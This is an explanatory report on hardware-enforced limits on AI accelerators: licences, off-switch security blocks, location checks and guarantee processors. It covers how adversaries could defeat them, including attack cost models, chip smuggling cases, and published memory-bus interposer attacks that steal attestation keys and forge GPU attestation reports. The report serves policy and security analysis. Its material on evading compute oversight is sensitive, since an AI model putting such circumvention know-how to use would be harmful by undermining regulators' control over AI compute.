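# How hardware-enforced restrictions on AI chips could still be defeated: supply chains, state orders, physical access and ageing cryptography

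## What is a hardware-enforced AI restriction, and what does it depend on?

A hardware-enforced restriction is a limit on the use of an AI chip that is applied by the chip's own circuits or by its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. Most limits on AI chips today work through law or contract, as when a government forbids a shipment or a cloud company closes an account. These limits do little once someone who ignores them has the chip. A chip with a built-in restriction would stop, slow down or send a report when someone used it without permission, wherever it was.

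The chips are AI accelerators, which carry out thousands of multiplications and additions at once, while an ordinary processor carries out a few operations at a time, in almost any order. This suits AI because training and running a model consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Much of the published work uses Nvidia's H100 as its example, though it is no longer the newest accelerator. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, the microscopic switches that make up every digital circuit. Developers of the most capable AI systems link thousands of accelerators together in data centres.

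### Why put limits in the chip

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why regulators focus on chips rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, states can deny people access to advanced chips, and the number of arithmetic operations gives a rough measure of a model's capability. US export controls already deny advanced chips to some countries. But these controls rely on someone being able to verify afterwards where a chip went and who uses it, and they provide no way to do so.

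*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that AI chips end up in China and other countries without authorisation, though nobody knows how many. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) raises a different concern, that a leading laboratory might discover that a common way of building AI produces power-seeking systems that could develop bioweapons. Governments might then want to halt chips quickly, including chips they cannot find. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers treaties, under which rival countries could prove to each other what computing they had done without revealing their models.

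The simplest of the proposed limits is an expiring licence, a signed, limited permission that a chip must receive to keep working. In one version that Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out.

A location check would tell regulators roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost below $1 million over several years. CSET is more cautious, expecting a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and warning that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require some form of location check. It was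 still under consideration for the Senate's defence authorisation act in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A limit on cluster size would cap the speed at which a chip exchanges data with chips outside an approved group. One proposal sets the cap at 1 gigabyte a second. The buyer could run modest jobs but not link thousands of chips for a frontier training run. The proposal is less effective now, because work that Ansari cites has shown that newer training methods can manage with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

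Usage reports would record how much computing a chip has done. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power draw, and a licence could cap these counts. But engineers built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for restricting anyone determined to cheat.

A newer idea is to slow a chip by adjustable amounts instead of stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) restricted parts of a simulated Nvidia A100's memory system while it ran typical language-model workloads. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. They have tested this only in simulation.

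### Signatures, firmware and the root of trust

All of these limits need to distinguish genuine messages from forged ones, and the main designs use digital signatures to do this. A signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key, and uses the private key to create a signature for each message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so the signer can publish the public key or build it into millions of chips.

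Manufacturers already use signatures to protect firmware. They sign each version, and the chip checks the signature every time it starts, a process called secure boot. A chip may also keep a version counter that only goes up, so that its owner cannot go back to an older, validly signed version that lacks the restriction.

The root of trust is the small part of a chip, usually with fixed keys and code, on which all its other security checks depend. It performs the first check, so nothing earlier can verify it. On the H100, it relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. If an attacker could replace the root of trust, every later check would still run correctly but would approve whatever the attacker wanted.

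Attestation uses the same technique in the other direction. The chip signs a statement about what it is and what software it runs, and an outsider checks the signature using the manufacturer's record of the chip's public key. A chip needs only a public key to check a licence, and an attacker gains nothing by stealing it, but attestation requires the chip to hold a private key of its own. Anyone who extracts that private key can sign false statements in the chip's name.

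### One licence cycle in Petrie's off-switch

Petrie's 2025 design scatters thousands of security blocks across the accelerator. Each is a small circuit that checks for a valid licence before it lets a necessary part of the chip work. That part can be very simple, such as a switch that routes a data packet left or right depending on its address. The authoriser is the person or body that holds the keys for signing licences. Petrie doesn't specify who this should be, but mentions national regulators and groups of countries under a treaty. Each block goes through the following cycle.

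1. The chip powers on. The block sets its counter, the usage allowance, to zero, and the part of the chip that it controls does not run.
2. The block generates a nonce, a number used only once, which ties a licence to a single request. In the main design this is a 128-bit random number from a tiny circuit of about 70 transistors.
3. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authoriser over a network or, if need be, on a storage device.
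4. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence valid for that nonce and sends it back.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring and confirms that the licence matches its current nonce. If so, it raises the allowance by a set amount.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block halts its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. A smuggler can block a conventional "off" signal by keeping the chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, but a deadman's switch turns the chip off when new licences stop arriving. Honest owners also need a steady supply of licences, so Petrie suggests making each one last for days, long enough to repair a broken connection. A thief could also use the chip for those days, provided it stays powered on.

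The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion earlier licences, the chance of a new nonce repeating an old one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The messages can be carried by anyone, because altering a licence invalidates its signature, and a copied licence won't work on another block, which accepts only a licence containing its own current nonce.

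An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to defeat a computer's security, and using thousands of blocks is meant to change that. If many blocks stop routing or adding, the chip's results are worthless, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the working circuitry packed around them.

The blocks take up little room on the chip. The largest part of each is the circuit that checks signatures, which has roughly 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, with some allowance for the other parts, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of an 80-billion-transistor chip. Ansari thinks the transistor budget is tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against side channels, which leak secret data through power use or timing. The side-channel concern doesn't apply to the main design,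 which stores no secret that could leak. Even blocks five times as large would occupy only 2.5% of the chip.

The blocks therefore face bigger obstacles than the space they take up. Accelerator designers would have to cooperate, thousands of extra circuits would complicate the layout, and a flaw in the blocks could lock out paying customers. Petrie also expects some data centres to object to sending out even the roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces that each request involves, particularly those that keep their machines off the internet for security. Nobody has yet built an accelerator with these blocks.

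### Two other designs

A year earlier, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had proposed a licence that needs no new circuits. After a firmware update from the manufacturer, the chip would compute only with a licence, a small signed file that specifies the chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's sample licence allowed 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about a week at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second.

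The chip would accept a licence only if it named that chip, had a higher serial number than any licence used before, and carried a valid signature from the regulator. The chip would then store the serial number in memory that the owner cannot easily change, and start counting down. The random nonce was a fallback for chips without such memory. The regulator's public key would be stored in the firmware and protected by the manufacturer's signature, so the design depends on both the regulator's private key, which signs licences, and the manufacturer's, which signs firmware.

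The scheme was attractive because it seemed quick to deploy. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that chips already sold would receive the update within a year. That has not happened. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), offline licensing, as the scheme is usually called, does not exist on current hardware, and chips without suitable firmware cannot acquire it later. Petrie also conceded that the scheme was open to physical attack, though such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The 2025 design largely responds to that weakness, since a firmware licence concentrates the decision in a few places where one successful intervention may be enough.

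Petrie and Aarne instead propose a guarantee processor, a separate processor beside the AI chip that monitors its use and applies agreed rules. In the version they propose for stronger guarantees, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, so it need not rely on the accelerator's own usage reports. For instance, it could add up the operations of many accelerators during a training run and sign a certificate that the total stayed below an agreed figure. The parties to an agreement could also change the rules later by approving an update, whereas a security block's function is fixed by its circuit design.

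The guarantee processor sits inside a sealed enclosure. The enclosure may be tamper-evident, which means it shows afterwards that someone opened it, or tamper-responsive, which means it reacts at once, for example by erasing its keys. A strong enclosure lets designers concentrate their defences in one place. As Ansari observes, it also creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published figures on how much performance an accelerator would lose by passing all its traffic through a second processor.

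Petrie and Aarne would put the guarantee processor on the accelerator for the best security, but a plug-in device or a replacement network card would be available sooner. They estimate that the integrated version would take one to four years to reach all leading chip designs, and that older chips would stop mattering for frontier AI 2.7 to 3.9 years later, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. If that work started in December 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if growth in the world's stock of AI chips slowed, because older chips would stay relevant for longer. The security blocks also need new chips, so they would take about as long.

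### What exists today

The components of a hardware-enforced restriction are already available commercially. Nvidia's H100, a type of accelerator called a GPU, has a root of trust, secure boot and attestation. Nvidia built these features so that cloud customers could share machines safely, and a RAND study that Ansari quotes found that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

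Location checks are the most developed of these restrictions. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software for monitoring large numbers of accelerators, and the company says it already covers more than 100,000. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia's location technology uses network delay, not GPS. It was optional for customers at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia presents the tool as a way to verify where its products are and whether they are genuine, not as a way to switch them off. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported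 Chips*).

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 is the best available guide to the rest. It covers 20 mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and rates the readiness of each on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear way to be built. Some mechanisms appear on more than one step because a weak version is closer to deployment than a strong one.

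| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Location check by software and network delay | Near-term |
| Licensing and attestation built on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| The same, able to resist a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering of operations | Requires R&D |
| Off-switch made of security blocks | Requires R&D |
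| Guarantee processor that certifies past computing | Requires R&D |
| On-chip limit on cluster size | Speculative |
| Training run that starts only when several parties sign | Speculative |

None of the eight currently deployable entries is a restriction that the chip itself applies. They are measures like cloud billing records, electricity monitoring, site inspections and the export controls themselves. Ansari based the ratings on published literature and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so a company with unpublished work may be further along. According to recent taxonomies of this kind, as summarised by Ma and Forzani in July 2026, enforcement mechanisms in particular are still mostly policy proposals and not something a chip designer could build.

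### Four assumptions

Different as the designs are, they all take four things for granted.

One assumption is that the device is intact. Ma and Forzani state this explicitly, allowing for an attacker who holds the chip but cannot alter its circuits. The other designs rely on physical protection to keep the device intact. The enclosure around a guarantee processor is meant to keep people out, and the security blocks are meant to make altering the circuits so laborious that few people would try it on many chips. The firmware licence adds the least protection, relying on whatever the chip already has.

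The restriction also depends on the factory building the device as designed. A buyer or regulator cannot inspect every circuit in a chip with 80 billion transistors. If someone changed the circuits before manufacture, perhaps to make a circuit block accept a second public key as well as the proper one, the chip would still pass every ordinary test.

These restrictions also assume that only the rightful authoriser can sign. A signature proves which key produced a licence, but not who held the key or why they used it. For the firmware licence, the assumption must also cover the manufacturer's key, and for the guarantee processor, it must cover the keys that approve new rules. The assumption can fail even if no key is stolen, for example if a government orders a manufacturer to sign altered firmware.

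Finally, the restriction depends on its cryptography remaining secure. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, a standard and well-tested method that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. A website can switch to another method with a software update, but a public key and checking circuit in a chip's wiring can't be changed without replacing the chip. Accelerators designed now could still be running in the mid-2030s.

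A residual attack route is a way for one of these four assumptions to fail while the mechanism works as specified. The clearest example is a stolen signing key, because every block on every chip correctly accepts the thief's licence as valid and lets the chip run. The term excludes programming errors in the licence check, which are faults in the mechanism itself, and the purchase of older chips that never carried the restriction.

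## Who would attack such a restriction, and what would count as success?

How easily any of these assumptions fails depends on who wants it to fail, how much they can spend and whether they mind getting caught. Security researchers call all such people adversaries, whether they work for a company dodging a regulation or a hostile state.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues adopt the same three settings in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

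How strong the physical protection has to be depends on how much the attacker fears discovery. CNAS thinks a tamper-evident device could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Evidence of tampering won't deter an attacker who no longer fears discovery, so in an openly adversarial setting the device has to withstand the attack or disable itself.

Ansari sorts attackers by type. Commercial actors want to save on licensing costs or avoid reporting, and mostly look for weakly protected firmware or mistakes in the licence check. Existing features such as signed firmware can in principle stop them. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can also carry out some physical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use to extract its secrets. States have specialised laboratories and can edit individual circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible even for them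 to do this to thousands of chips. The more serious threat from a state is a change made before delivery, which affects a whole production run.

Petrie designs against two attackers. The main one is a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion and real hardware expertise that wants to unlock chips in bulk. The harder one to defend against is a state that holds the chips and attacks them openly. It may have helped design or make them, may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography, and may already own much of the equipment.

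The models mostly agree, but they don't handle smuggled chips equally well. In Ansari's scheme, a commercial actor is the weakest opponent. But a company in China that holds smuggled chips may have little reason to hide what it does to them, because selling export-controlled chips is legal there, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI. Such a company has a commercial budget but, like an open attacker, doesn't mind being discovered. For exported chips, the attacker's location may be a better guide than its budget to whether tamper evidence will work.

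### Why 10,000 chips and not one

The attacker's goal depends on the restriction. To defeat a licence, the attacker must get the chip to compute without permission. To defeat a location check or a usage report, the attacker only has to falsify the chip's statements, for instance with a copied private key. Someone might also turn the restriction against honest owners. Petrie therefore requires that nobody can use the security blocks to shut down legitimate chips, leak data or corrupt results.

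Petrie's main goal, though, is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. One unlocked chip would hardly matter for frontier AI. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues gave the example of frontier developers using more than 100,000 H100s for training.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, one chip would need almost 800 years to reach the threshold, while 10,000 chips would need 29 days. Someone who unlocks 50 chips has therefore defeated the restriction on them but gained little, because reaching the threshold would still take about 16 years.

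The goal leaves out people who need less computing. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, according to work that Ansari cites. On the assumptions above, 100 chips could fine-tune such a model in a month. Running a finished model can also take far fewer chips than training it. A restriction that tolerates a few hundred unlocked chips offers little protection against either use.

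### One chip at a time, or all at once

Some attacks, such as editing a chip's circuits, cost nearly as much on the thousandth chip as on the first because someone has to repeat the work on each chip. A class break is an attack that, once developed, works on every device of the same kind at little extra cost. A stolen signing key or a firmware flaw that every chip shares can make a class break possible.

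Designers try to rule out class breaks by giving each chip its own keys. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Makes a Chip Tamper Proof*, a trade article, explains that cracking one device then doesn't reveal the secrets in the others. But unique keys don't protect against a mistake in the design the chips share.

A simple formula captures the difference:

total cost = F + n × c

F is the cost of developing the attack, c is the cost of applying it to each chip, and n is the number of chips. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody can measure F or c for a restriction that does not exist.

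| | Attack repeated on each chip | Class break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F | $5 million | $100 million |
| c | $40,000 | $100 |
| Total for 10,000 chips | $405 million | $101 million |
| Cost per chip | $40,500 | $10,100 |
| Total for 100,000 chips | $4.005 billion | $110 million |
| Cost per chip | $40,050 | $1,100 |

For a handful of chips, the repeated attack is much cheaper than the class break. The two cost the same at about 2,400 chips, and beyond that the class break is cheaper by a growing margin.

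Whether these sums are large depends on the price of the chips. In the biggest US smuggling case, Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 per chip including its share of the server. Those purchases were made in 2024 and 2025, so prices in late 2026 may differ. At $31,000, the repeated attack costs more than the chip. The class break adds about a third to the price of each chip for an attacker with 10,000 chips, and less than 4% for an attacker with 100,000.

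A high cost per chip may still not be enough. If Petrie's billion-dollar project had to buy its chips at $31,000 each and then unlock them, it would end up with about 14,000 usable chips using the repeated attack, or about 29,000 using the class break. Both are above the 10,000 that the design is supposed to prevent. The repeated attack would have to cost more than about $68,500 per chip to keep the project below that number.

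The formula also leaves out failed attempts. If the repeated attack ruined half the chips, the same billion dollars would yield only about 7,000. This is a good reason to place the security circuits right beside the working ones, as Petrie suggests, because making tampering destructive can achieve the goal without making each attempt more expensive.

Ansari proposes a different test, which is whether circumvention would cost commercial and non-state attackers more than compliance. That test suits a company trying to avoid a fee, but not a buyer whom the authoriser would always refuse, because that buyer cannot comply at any price. Such a buyer would compare the attack with other ways of getting computing power, such as renting it or using older chips without the restriction. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally let Chinese customers use chips in data centres outside China, subject to sanctions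 screening and limits on end use. An extra $40,000 per chip might therefore deter a company that can rent, but not a secret project that can't risk using someone else's machines.

### What smuggling shows about motive and access

Smuggling is the best available evidence that people will pay to get around limits on AI chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed charges against three men, including a co-founder of an American server manufacturer. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

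At $31,000 per chip, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips. If the charges are accurate, one group took a few weeks to move more chips than Petrie's figure of 10,000.

Other known cases are smaller. Epoch AI's list includes a college student with six chips and a company that, according to a plea deal, got 1,776 H100s into China. In a separate prosecution, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to send millions of dollars' worth of chips through Thailand. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips also reach China through purchases by universities.

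Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found, and the total is much less certain. Jacob Feldgoise, an author of CSET's September 2026 report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the more than ten schemes uncovered so far are a minimum. For the total, he pointed to statistical models by Epoch AI and CNAS. Tavenner quotes one estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts that senators were still pressing Nvidia's chief executive for numbers on 3 December 2026.

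CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through the end of 2025 is about 466,000 chips. Many of these were newer models, so together they had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total. The 90% range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's estimate allows for investigators having found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling.

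The two estimates agree fairly well, but Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is many times larger than 10,000 chips.

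Resale prices give a rough idea of what evasion is worth. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a premium of $15,500 to $31,000 on a $31,000 chip. The repeated attack in the example costs more than that per chip, while the class break costs less, even if it is used on only 10,000 chips. The developer of a class break could also sell it, so no single buyer would need a laboratory or a large fleet. If buyers of 466,000 smuggled chips shared the $100 million development cost, each would pay about $315 per chip, including the $100 for applying it.

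Smuggling is much weaker evidence of technical skill, because these chips had no built-in restriction to remove. The men charged in March 2026 allegedly relied on false documents and on thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas set out for auditors to count. Security cameras recorded one of the defendants and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers as they prepared replicas for a government inspection. Replicas could also defeat tamper-evident designs, which require an inspector to examine the real chip. Location checks might reveal that the real chip is gone, but they cannot show whether anyone has opened it.

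### Do AI tools lower the cost of developing an attack?

Some of the equipment behind F is getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues list scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them. They add that newer side-channel methods use machine learning to defeat established protections. But chips now have smaller features and more layers of wiring, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the right spot.

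AI tools for reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a finished product works, could reduce F further. Firmware is software, so a tool that can analyse an unfamiliar program should also help with firmware, provided the attacker can obtain a readable copy. That could make it cheaper to find a flaw in a firmware licence.

AI's success with software may not carry over to physical circuits. An AI agent can test a guess about a program by running it, thousands of times if needed, at very little cost. Testing a guess about a circuit may take a laboratory and a skilled operator, and may destroy the chip. AI could plausibly help to interpret microscope images or narrow down where to look, but results from software don't show how much time or money that would save.

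If AI does help, it will probably reduce F much more than c, because analysis is mostly a one-time cost while physical work recurs with each chip. If it cut F to a tenth for both attacks in the example, the cost of the repeated attack on 10,000 chips would fall only from $405 million to $400.5 million, but the cost of the class break would fall from $101 million to $11 million. The class break would become the cheaper attack at about 240 chips instead of about 2,400, which would bring it within reach of much smaller groups.

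Chip designers could use the same tools to look for flaws, and they have the complete design to work from. They can keep finding and correcting firmware flaws after the chips have been sold, but they have to find and fix flaws in the circuits before manufacture.

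## What can someone do who controls the server around the chip?

Some of the cheapest attacks don't require tampering with the AI chip. The chip sits in a server beside an ordinary processor, the CPU, which supplies the chip's firmware, sends it work and relays its messages to the outside world. The server's owner controls the software on the CPU and can also open the case. If a restriction relies on reports from the server, the owner may be able to forge them.

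### Why a GPU's report depends on the CPU

Nvidia built attestation into its GPUs as part of confidential computing, a set of features for customers who rent machines in someone else's data centre. These customers can encrypt their data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it lets one company run the chip while the manufacturer secures it and the customer controls the data.

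On current servers, this area is usually a confidential virtual machine, a self-contained software computer whose memory the CPU encrypts. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel also has SGX, which protects individual programs.

Nvidia's GPU protection can't work without a confidential virtual machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied this protection on the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They point out that the virtual machine holds the customer's code and data before the GPU receives them and has full power to configure the GPU. Anyone who compromises the virtual machine therefore undermines the GPU's protection.

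The program that checks the GPU also runs inside the virtual machine. The GPU signs its report with a key that it derives from the unique key Nvidia fused into it and from measurements of its firmware. The checking program traces the GPU's certificates back to Nvidia, checks with an Nvidia service that they are all still valid, and compares the measurements in the report with Nvidia's reference values. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work.

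A remote customer learns the result only through the virtual machine, so they also need a second report, signed by the CPU, to prove that the virtual machine is genuine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the same pairing of CPU and GPU reports on the newer B200. If the CPU's report is false, then even with a genuine GPU report the customer can't tell what software received that GPU report or whether the work ran on that GPU at all.

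Under the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out, these protections should withstand an attacker who controls the server's operating system and start-up firmware, tampers with traffic between the CPU and GPU, loads different firmware onto the GPU or unplugs it. The model assumes the attacker does not open the GPU's package to probe the wiring inside. It also does not cover availability, since whoever runs the server can always stop the work.

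A bigger limitation for an enforcement scheme is that the owner can turn off confidential computing and the GPU still computes as usual. A cloud customer can refuse to send data to a machine with it turned off, but an owner who wants to train a model on smuggled chips doesn't need customers.

### Four attacks on the server's memory

Since autumn 2025, two academic groups have published four attacks on the connection between a server's CPU and its memory. One group is centred on Georgia Tech and Purdue University, the other on KU Leuven in Belgium. All four attacks use an interposer, a small device installed on this connection to observe or interfere with the traffic.

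| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Systems affected | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX | Exposed protected secrets, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read and changed protected memory, falsified attestation |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted attestation keys, let unprotected GPU work pass attestation |
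| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Changed protected machines, forged attestation on TDX |

The cost figures for the first two attacks come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. Both work only with DDR4, an older type of server memory. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers expected that a more advanced device might also work against DDR5, the type in current servers, because nobody had fixed the underlying problem. About a year later, some of the same researchers proved this with DDRop.

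TEE.fail, which had reached DDR5 memory by then, bears most directly on AI chips. Earlier research put the cost of this kind of equipment at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, and they say a computer hobbyist could do the same. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which an owner already has. A news report that Schneier quotes says the attack takes three minutes.

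With this equipment, the team extracted the key that an Intel server uses to authenticate its attestation reports. Intel's service still gave the server the best security status, so a remote checker would have had no reason to doubt it. With the stolen key, the team could sign any report on any CPU.

Chuang and colleagues then tested what this meant for GPUs. They used software that runs applications inside TDX and tested it with a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while their work ran without any protection. The researchers also presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They didn't have to break into the GPU for either result.

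Other systems failed for the same reason. BuilderNet, a service for the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars a month, relies on TDX to stop its operators from cheating. The team showed that an operator could extract its secrets and profit from them without being detected. Secret Network, another blockchain project, shared one master key among all its machines, so an attack on one machine exposed the key for the whole network. A licensing scheme that shared one secret among all servers would have the same weakness.

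DDRop alters what the protected machine does, whereas TEE.fail only observes memory traffic to steal keys, which let an attacker lie about a machine. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) passed off old data as new to take control of memory that TDX should protect. They could then read another customer's virtual machine, or make their own machine falsely report that it had started with approved software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system and not just its secrecy. The researchers also interfered with protected machines on AMD processors, but they report forged attestation only for Intel's.

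The attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the device, after which the attack runs entirely in software. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made the attack easier to notice, but DDRop's board is small and runs at full speed. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a rogue technician, a tampered delivery or a government order could provide the necessary access, but an owner who wants to evade a restriction already has it.

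The $159 covers the parts for one device in a batch of ten, but not labour or research. Gu's team used test servers with eight GPUs, as did Asad and Grunseid. If one device per server is enough, the parts cost about $20 per GPU, or roughly $199,000 for the 10,000 chips that Petrie wants to keep out of unauthorised use. At $31,000 each, those chips would cost $310 million. Even with $2,000 of labour per server, the attack would cost about $2.7 million in total, less than 1% of the price of the chips. An attacker has to repeat it on every server, but the cost per chip could still be about as low as for the class break in the earlier example. However, the attack only produces a false report, so it would not unlock a chip that needs a licence to compute.

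### The design gaps behind the attacks

The attacks are cheap because the encryption of server memory omits some protections that would take a lot of resources at this scale. One problem is that the same data in the same place always looks the same after encryption, so an observer who can't read it can still see when a value recurs. These patterns can be enough to work out a secret key. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers had stronger protection. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave that up to increase the memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

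A server's main memory also has no way to prove that all its contents are current, a property called freshness. The CPU can therefore decrypt an old value correctly without detecting that a newer one should have replaced it. Licences in Petrie's off-switch use nonces to avoid this problem. Gu and colleagues found that each channel on the link between the CPU and the H100 keeps a counter that advances with every encrypted message, so an old message fails the check.

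An attacker can borrow a GPU report because the GPU's signature proves that a genuine GPU produced the report, but not which server that GPU is in. Normally the virtual machine provides that connection, because it communicates with the GPU over an encrypted link and the CPU attests to the virtual machine. An attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation can present a real report from one GPU while running the work on another, or on a GPU with its protections turned off.

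Software updates can't close all of these gaps. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of its current CPUs through an update, and the researchers expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. AMD had added a feature to its newest processors to hide encrypted data from the server's software, but it didn't protect against someone watching the memory connection, and the researchers still extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

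Intel (2025) recommends a stronger mode, available on its newer server CPUs, that checks whether someone has altered the encrypted memory and gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It would stop an attacker using DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the report of a virtual machine they had started themselves. The mode is a real improvement for cloud customers, but it does little for a regulator, because an owner evading a restriction wants to lie about their own machine.

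### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. In its reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD wrote that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" because SEV-SNP was never meant to cover physical attacks. In its own reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel had acknowledged in its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against someone with physical access.

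Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He has a point about the marketing, since the companies sell these features as protection from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the machines. But the manufacturers' position is workable for many customers, because a large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. These customers may reasonably worry more about software attacks than about the provider's technicians.

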